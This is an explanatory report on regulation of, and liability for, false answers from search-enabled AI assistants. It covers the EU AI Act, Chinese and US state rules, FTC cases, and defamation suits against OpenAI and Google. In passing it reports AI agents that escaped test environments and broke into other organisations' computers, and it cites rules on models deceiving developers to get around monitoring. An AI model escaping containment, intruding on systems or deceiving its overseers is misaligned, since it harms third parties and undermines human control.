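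The production instructions have a clearer effect. With search on, they add six points to A's error rate, or 30 questions. If 50 questions changed for the worse and 20 for the better, that increase is 3.6 standard errors. The auditor should also count refusals. Suppose A declines 9% of questions with the plain instructions and 2% with the production ones. It then answers 81% and 82% correctly, respectively, so demanding a direct answer produces one more correct answer and six more wrong ones per hundred questions.

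An auditor without the company's help could still compare the two models' answers from memory, test the live app and hire the adviser. Those results might lead the auditor to recommend model B, but using it would barely help users. Rewriting the instructions would prevent about six wrong answers in every hundred, but the auditor can't discover that without seeing the instructions.

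## Which does the law regulate, the model or the system?

An auditor can choose what to test, but a regulator can enforce only the duties that a law creates. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, sets separate duties for models and systems. China regulates services offered to the public, while California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models. American consumer-protection law mostly concerns what companies tell their customers.

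Suppose a five-person firm pays a large developer for access to its model. The firm adds its own search index of government pages on welfare benefits, writes a system prompt and offers the assistant to the public under its own name. A carer who earns €420 a week asks whether she can claim an allowance. The earnings limit was €400 until January and is now €450, but the index still holds last year's page, with its date at the top. The model repeats the old limit without mentioning the date, and she doesn't apply. The firm hadn't updated its index, and the model disregarded a sign that the page was out of date.

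### Where the AI Act draws the line

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system under the Act as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different systems. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, but according to one of its recitals (explanatory notes), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

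Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

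The boundary between model and system is still unclear in places. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 policy and technical documents and finds that most definitions go back to work by the OECD, which never meant its definitions to settle who is responsible for harm. The paper proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A small trained add-on that adjusts the weights is therefore part of the model, while a search index and a system prompt are not. By this definition, everything the benefits firm added belongs to the system.

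The Act then assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The large developer is the provider of the model, and the firm is the provider of the system. If a charity used the firm's assistant to advise its clients, the charity would be a deployer. OpenAI and Anthropic are the providers of both the model and the system for their own apps. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that selling a product also counts as putting the model inside it on the market, so a developer can't avoid a model provider's duties by keeping its model inside its own product.

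### When a change creates a new model provider

The Act doesn't settle who is responsible once another company modifies a model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarized in the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, that company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only its own modification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes.

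Few companies will come near that threshold. Suppose the developer's model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train. The firm decides to fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of benefits guidance, roughly 75 million words. A standard estimate of the computing power needed is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly 56,000 times as much. Adding a search index uses no training compute.

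Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to truthfulness. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate on HalluHard without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning that uses little computing power could raise a model's error rate, for example by teaching it to stop declining questions it can't answer. A firm that did this would be responsible for the resulting system, but it would probably have none of a model provider's duties.

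### Does any duty cover an ordinary mistake?

The basic duties of model providers are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

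Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. None of the four sets a standard for accuracy. The second comes closest, since a tendency to ignore the dates on retrieved pages is surely a limitation. But the Act's minimum list for this information, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, starts with items such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and release date, and doesn't require an error rate.

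Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act defines systemic risk as a danger specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Developers can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers deception aimed at large populations or at people making high-stakes decisions. The chapter also lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that may contribute to systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to examine hallucination as a cause of large-scale danger, but a wrong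 answer given to one carer is far below that level.

The Act does have an accuracy rule for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires their accuracy to be "appropriate", and providers must state the level in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include a public authority's assessment of who is eligible for essential benefits, so the rule would apply if the benefits office used the firm's assistant to help decide claims. The firm's public assistant only gives advice, so it probably falls outside the rule, although its mistake can cost the carer just as much.

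The accuracy rule does not apply yet either. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as benefits decisions.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the amended Act will also improve the flow of information between companies. Suppose a company turns a general-purpose assistant into a system for deciding benefits claims. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply only a model for a high-risk system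 must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. A benefits firm whose assistant isn't high-risk can't demand this information or access, though it would find both useful.

The firm must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Other EU laws can also apply. For instance, data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but an earnings limit isn't personal data.

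### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, it can demand API access or access to the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, so the provider can't study the questions. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

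Which authority supervises a system depends on who made it. The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose model and product come from the same company or group, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, such as the AI Overviews in Google Search. Fines for these systems can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*.

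The benefits assistant combines one company's model with another company's index, so a national authority supervises it, rather than the AI Office, which has the best access to the model. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. This procedure applies only to investigations of high-risk systems.

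The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. By 6 December it was still assessing their replies and had not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, possibly in December or January. The inquiries concern AI agents that got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face.

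The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October. A ruling would help settle when duties begin for a model still being tested, but would probably do little to clarify whether a developer has a legal duty to give accurate answers.

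### China regulates the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company counts as a provider even if it supplies its service through an API.

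The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no current model could meet. The weaker final text requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its content more accurate and reliable. Providers also bear the responsibility of a producer of online content. A separate rule requires them to take steps to improve the truthfulness and accuracy of training data.

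These are the only rules compared here that directly address the accuracy of an everyday chatbot. In the benefits case, the firm would have to show that it took reasonable steps, and an index nearly a year out of date would be hard to defend. The developer might also have duties, but it is debatable whether selling API access to businesses counts as serving the public.

The measures serve censorship as well as consumer protection, because they forbid content that the state considers subversive or harmful to its image. A provider that follows all of them may therefore have to give an incomplete answer about politics. The same rules could make answers about benefits more accurate and answers about history less accurate.

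A Chinese criminal case gives some idea of how a court may separate the model from the system. The court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that it blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the content. The case was about obscenity, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a false answer.

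### California and New York regulate the largest developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

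Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must also have certain causes, such as help with making weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Thousands of wrong answers about benefits wouldn't qualify, whatever they cost in total.

SB 53 addresses honesty in two narrow ways. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks. It can also require them to report an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Neither rule covers what a model tells the public.

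New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It is due to apply from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The benefits firm has no duties under either law, since it never trained a frontier model.

### Consumer law and the accuracy a company advertises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that long predates AI. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The ban covers both developers and small firms.

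Cases about accuracy have been about advertising. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that it was 53% accurate on general text. A 2024 case brought under Texas law was about hallucination rates. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. The settlement requires the company to define any such measure it advertises and explain the calculation, which is more than the AI Act requires of most chatbots.

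A drawback of this approach is that a company can avoid being accused of publishing a false error rate by publishing none. The approach also leaves the carer's case uncertain. If the firm advertised "always up-to-date benefits advice", the stale index made that claim misleading. If it promised nothing and warned users to check with the benefits office, the FTC would have to argue that the wrong answer was itself a deceptive statement by the firm, or that running such a service was unfair. Both arguments are harder to make about a single mistake.

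The FTC's 2026 inquiries may test how far existing consumer-protection law applies to AI companies. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If internal test results contradicted a company's public statements, ordinary deception law could apply, whether the statements were about the model or the product.

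### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

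The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors a month before the standards arrive. None of the announced deadlines concerns the truthfulness of answers. The January standards could cover truthfulness, for example by requiring checks on the figures that companies publish in system cards. But an auditor of internal controls might only confirm that a company has a procedure for measuring errors, without measuring the errors independently.

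Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty in itself. But if a company falsely tells customers that it has an independent auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The benefits firm did not sign the Accord, so the Accord affects it only if the developer is one of the six.

### What falls between the two companies

The table applies each regime to the carer's wrong answer, as if the same events had happened in each place.

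| Regime | The small firm | The model's developer | Does a duty cover the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tell users they are dealing with an AI | Document the model and explain its limitations; manage systemic risk if the model is large enough | No, unless the use is high-risk |
| China's Interim Measures | Take effective measures to improve accuracy | The same, if API access counts as a public service | Yes, as a duty to take measures |
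| California and New York | None | Plan for and report on catastrophic risks | No |
| FTC Act | Don't mislead customers about the assistant | Don't mislead customers about the model | Mainly if the firm oversold the assistant |
| White House Accord | None | Form a safety team and hire an auditor, if it signed | Not under the announced deadlines |

Under the EU rules, nobody has to test the model and the index together. The developer tested its model before the firm's index existed, and the firm has no general duty to test its assistant's accuracy or to keep its pages current. The developer may know from its own tests that the model often ignores dates on retrieved pages, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to pass that on. The firm can complain to the AI Office about the developer, but to succeed it would have to show that the developer broke one of its duties, such as explaining the model's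 limitations. Showing that the answer was wrong wouldn't be enough. Whether the carer can claim compensation is a separate question, and the Commission's guidelines expressly don't apply to liability law.

### Who should have the duty?

The main argument for putting duties on developers is that they can fix a fault once for every product built on the model. They also have the test results and can retrain the model, whereas a five-person firm lacks the results and can't retrain it. Rules aimed at the product can leave the source of a problem in place. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the data used to train its model. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, although the data may have remained in the weights.

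A developer can't see every customer's search index or correct a page it has never received. If the law held the developer responsible for errors in every product built on its model, it might refuse customers in sensitive fields or train the model to decline all questions about benefits. People who can't afford an adviser would lose more than those who can.

The firm chose the subject, the pages and the instructions, and it is the only one of the two companies that could have replaced the old page. That is a strong reason to give it a duty of its own. Testing would be a real but not prohibitive expense in this case. Grading 500 answers at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, roughly a week's work for one person, and the firm could check a smaller sample after each update. This weakens the usual objection that small companies can't afford to test. A better objection is that testing only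 helps with faults the firm can fix. If the model keeps ignoring dates, the firm can remove old pages or change its instructions, but it can't retrain the model, and it has little power to make a large supplier do so.

Placing duties on both companies would match this division of control, but each may assume that the other has done the checking, and after an error each can blame the other's component. RAGChecker and *Legal RAG Bench* illustrate that experts applying reasonable rules can assign the same error to different components, so a law that simply made both companies "responsible for accuracy" would lead to many disputes.

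More specific duties would avoid much of this. The law could require the developer to report how often its model repeats outdated or contradicted text from a retrieved page, and require the firm to test the finished assistant and record when it last updated each page. Once its postponed rules apply, the AI Act will impose a similar duty on high-risk systems, to disclose known failure modes. The EU could extend that duty to any assistant that advises the public on benefits, health or legal rights, but this would add paperwork for thousands of small services, some of them harmless. Disclosure would also help only if the developer had measured the right thing, since a closed-book test of the model would never have revealed that it ignores the date on a page.

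## Who is liable when a search-enabled system states a falsehood?

To recover the allowance she missed, the carer in the benefits example would have to sue someone. She can't sue for defamation, because the false statement was about an earnings limit, not her. She could try negligence, negligent misrepresentation or product liability, and each might have a different defendant.

### Four kinds of claim

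The details vary by country, but the outline is similar in most.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must show | Likeliest defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The person or company the statement is about | Someone else received a damaging false statement about them; often also fault | The company that published the answer |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | Carelessness that caused a loss | The deployer; sometimes the developer or search provider |
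| Negligent misrepresentation | Someone who relied on the statement | A duty of care, a careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | The business that gave the answer |
| Product liability | Someone who suffered a kind of harm the law covers | A defect that caused the harm, usually without proof of carelessness | The maker of the product or of a faulty component |

A source website is normally liable only for its own words. If its page defames someone, the victim can sue the site, but the site has done nothing wrong if its page is accurate and the system misstates it.

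A developer that only sells access to its model is also hard to hold liable, since it neither chose the pages nor dealt with the user. To win a negligence claim, the carer would have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers, and courts are reluctant to find such a duty when the loss is purely financial. She has a better case against the five-person firm, which offered her the advice.

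### American defamation cases

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence. Under either standard, a court looks for fault in people at the company, because the law does not attribute a state of mind to a model.

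Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The lawsuit existed but had nothing to do with him. When the journalist gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it replied that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary anyway. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found first that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The disclaimers and the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the summary both counted in OpenAI's favour, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). A search product that displayed the same summary beside a working link would give readers more reason to believe it.

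The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google over statements by their AI systems. Meta settled the first suit in August 2025, so no court ruled on its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The second suit concerns 22 statements, including false claims of sexual assault and a criminal record, which Google does not defend as true. In July 2026, Judge Adams in Delaware refused to dismiss the suit against Google (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

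Google relied heavily on the Walters ruling. Adams replied that the Georgia court ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence, including on which warnings the journalist received. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Starbuck also alleges that he had warned Google, whose legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams noted that inventing sources, as Starbuck alleges Google's AI did, can support a finding of actual malice.

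Two of Starbuck's main allegations rest on what the AI wrote about itself. It "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and described a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let both allegations stand because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. The AI's statements would be poor evidence at a trial, because models often misreport their own actions and a chatbot normally has no access to a count of what other users were told.

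Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence from former customers in its suit against Google. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, as PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports. There had been no such lawsuit. Google's AI Overview cited many sources, but the complaint alleges that none of them reported one, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. The only ruling so far is procedural. In January 2026, a federal judge found that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported. Wolf River had attached a letter to its complaint putting its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

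James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, also alleges that an overview cited a source for a claim the source didn't contain. In May 2025, Google told users that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". Keene had befriended a prisoner who was serving one, so the system may have merged the two men. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene amended his complaint in October to cover false statements from as late as 28 September. He says Google had privately apologised for the earlier ones. He seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint and apparently $250 million later in it.

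Google has argued in Illinois that ordinary users wouldn't take an overview as fact because of its disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). That argument is awkward for a company that offers overviews as answers. In Keene's case, the judge found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, so he couldn't dismiss the claim on that basis.

### A chatbot that contradicted its own link

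Negligent misrepresentation is a suitable claim for users who act on a false answer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight to a grandmother's funeral after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt didn't open it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by Rivers, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt. The airline had suggested, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that a consumer need not check one part of a company's website against another,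 according to Business Law Today. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, as Thompson reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any. A false answer affects a customer the same way whether it came from a script, a model's memory or a misread web page. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was describing Air Canada's own rules, whereas the carer's firm was describing the government's. If the firm had told the carer to check with the benefits office, a court might also find her reliance on the answer less reasonable.

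### German courts and the operator's own statement

In Germany, claimants do not have to prove fault when they ask for an injunction to stop a false statement being repeated. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court granted one against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it appeared on the company's account. It did not examine whether Grok had found the claim somewhere or made it up.

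The Munich court looked much more closely at where the falsehood came from. Someone had searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered "yes" and listed fraudulent practices. The publisher and its subsidiary said the overview had confused them with unrelated companies. One of the overview's sources, a law firm's warning, didn't mention either of them.

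On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that the overview was Google's own statement. German law protects search engines from most liability for the pages they list, partly because they can't check the whole web and people couldn't use the internet without them. The judges gave several reasons why this protection doesn't extend to overviews:

- Google's AI evaluates what it finds and presents it in its own words and structure.
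- Some of the claims did not appear in any of the linked pages.
- Only Google controls the AI, and it can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors.
- People can still use the web without overviews.

The court added that the publishers couldn't have sued the source websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, some victims would have nobody to sue. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that users' ability to disprove a statement doesn't excuse it, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

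The ruling is preliminary, awards no damages, and was not final when the broadcaster DW reported it. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor. Other German courts have been more cautious. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for false overviews, but refused an injunction because it found the disputed text correct in context, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains. The court reasoned that users see them as summaries of other people's pages. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling, but the two courts disagree about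 how an ordinary user reads a summary.

The table gives the origin of each falsehood, which in the pending cases is only what the claimant alleges.

| Case | Origin of the falsehood | Did the origin affect the ruling? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Model invented it without opening a page | Partly; ChatGPT had said it couldn't open links | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Unknown | No | Moffatt won, February 2024 |
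| Wolf River v. Google | Synthesis or invention; no cited page supported it | No ruling on this yet | Pending; Google's move to federal court failed, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Not established | No ruling | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Model invented claims and sources | Partly; invented sources can suggest malice | Pending; motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Synthesis; the cited article allegedly didn't say it | Not the main issue so far | Pending; complaint amended, October 2026 |
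| Campact v. xAI | Not established | No | Injunction, September 2025 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Synthesis of pages about different companies | Yes, it was central | Injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

None of these falsehoods is known to have been copied accurately from a web page. In the United States, a falsehood copied that way would be the easiest kind to defend.

### Section 230 and the sentence nobody else wrote

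Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover content the service helped to create. Courts often ask whether the service "materially contributed" to whatever makes the content unlawful.

If an assistant quotes a defamatory sentence from a news site and names the site, Section 230 probably protects the assistant's operator because the information is someone else's. The victim can still sue the news site.

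Protection can extend to misleading extracts too. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results ran together text about two unrelated court cases, so that a man appeared to be involved in a child indecency case. A federal appeals court found Google immune because it had only trimmed and displayed text from another site. A company defending an AI summary could argue that the summary does the same thing in a more readable form.

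That argument is weak when no page contains the claim. If Wolf River is right about the cited sources, only Google provided the statement that the attorney general had sued. The Munich facts would make a closer case in an American court. Suppose one page accurately reports a scam by company A, another accurately describes company B, and the summary says that B runs the scam. Other people supplied the facts, but the system supplied the link between B and the scam, which is the only defamatory part. The "material contribution" test should therefore leave the operator unprotected.

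American courts have had few chances to settle this question. In the Starbuck case, Google sought dismissal with arguments about publication, malice and damages, and accepted for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. The nearest rulings are about advertising. On the same day in March 2026, one California judge decided two cases about allegedly fraudulent ads on Meta's platforms and reached different conclusions about Section 230, according to the law firm Finnegan. In one of them, *Bouck*, the judge let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of the ads. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge assumed the allegations were true and that the decision doesn't bind other courts.

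A procedural ruling from August 2026 may matter just as much. A federal appeals court for the western states dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that had denied it Section 230 immunity. Meta had argued that such denials qualify for immediate appeal, but in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), an opinion by Judge Nguyen, the court found that it had no jurisdiction. The case wasn't about AI answers, but an AI company that loses on Section 230 early in a case there may now have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go to trial, before it can appeal. Those documents could include search logs that show claimants where a falsehood came from.

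### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

A product liability claim usually doesn't require proof of carelessness, which would help people who can't see inside a system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems and cloud-based software, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

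The injured person can sue both the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component. A model built into an assistant would probably count as a component. A search service might too, because the directive defines components to include digital services that a product needs in order to work. Its recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, which closely resembles a live search index.

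Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer therefore couldn't use it if a silent update caused the defect. If another company substantially modifies the product, that company takes on the manufacturer's liability for the changes.

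The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume this if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that a defect was likely.

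But only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also used that data privately.

| False answer | Loss | Is this kind of loss covered? |
|---|---|---|
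| An outdated earnings limit | The carer's allowance | No, purely financial |
| An invented fraud accusation | A publisher's reputation and sales | No |
| An invented court ruling | A lawyer's fee | No, purely financial |
| A wrong medicine dose | A patient's liver damage | Yes |
| A wrong command for freeing disk space | A family's photographs | Yes |

Even in the last two cases, the claimant has to show that the false answer made the product defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals likewise exclude information itself from the rules.

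A company could argue that a wrong dose from its assistant is just information, like the newspaper's horseradish column. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries its author's words, while the assistant produced the wrong dose by malfunctioning. The courts have yet to decide, but the patient's argument seems stronger when a company sells the assistant for medical use, and weaker when a general chatbot gives the answer with a clear warning.

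American law draws a similar line between a product and the ideas it expresses. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. Someone suing over a false answer might therefore do better to challenge a design choice, such as an instruction always to give a direct answer.

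Europeans whose losses fall outside the directive, including the carer and the Munich publishers, have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Who should pay for a satirical page?

When one company runs the model, the search engine and the app, as Google does, victims know whom to sue, but often several companies are involved. Suppose a satirical website reports that a mayor sold the town fountain to pay gambling debts, with a satire label at the foot of the page. A search provider returns the page to a small firm's assistant, which runs on a large developer's model. The firm's harness keeps only the first 300 words, which cuts off the label, and the model repeats the story as fact. The mayor loses €30,000 of consulting work.

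A suit against the satirist would be weak because the page, read in context, made no factual claim. The false statement first appeared in the assistant's answer, so Section 230 would probably protect the search provider for returning the page but might not protect the firm.

One proposal would divide liability by control, which was important to the Munich court's reasoning. The firm controlled the cut that removed the label, so it would bear most of the loss. If the harness had passed on the label and the model had ignored it, the developer would bear more. This seems fair, but applying it requires logs the mayor doesn't have, and experts often disagree about which component caused an error.

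Another proposal would put liability on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply. Suppose 200 firms use the same search provider, and their assistants together repeat satire as fact 100 times a year, causing €5,000 of harm each time, or €500,000 in all. Any one of three precautions would prevent 80% of this harm, or €400,000. The provider could label satirical sites for €40,000 a year, the firms could each keep a blocklist for €1,000 (€200,000 in total), or the developer could retrain its model for €300,000. The provider would therefore be liable, because its precaution costs the least.

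Each precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, so a court that looked at one company at a time might find all three careless. But once the provider labels the sites, only €100,000 of harm remains, and neither of the other precautions is worth its cost. The provider should therefore bear the mayor's loss, even though the firm removed the label. This gives the provider a reason to label the sites, but a court would need cost figures that each company keeps private. The answer would also change for a firm that runs its own index.

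Companies can also divide liability by contract. The developer's terms might make the firm pay for any claim over the assistant's answers. This makes liability predictable and lets insurers price it, but a five-person firm has little power to negotiate. The mayor never signed the contract, so it can't limit his claim. A company also can't rely on terms it doesn't put in evidence. Air Canada's contractual defence failed partly because it never gave the tribunal the relevant part of the contract, as a passage Daly and Hedley quote in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows.

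Under joint liability, the mayor could recover the full €30,000 from any company legally responsible for the harm, and the companies would then settle their shares among themselves. Suppose a court assigns 60% to the firm and 20% each to the provider and the developer, and the firm goes bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the mayor would get €12,000. Under joint liability he would get €30,000, but the provider and the developer would each pay €15,000 instead of €6,000. They might respond by refusing to supply small firms or by requiring them to carry insurance.

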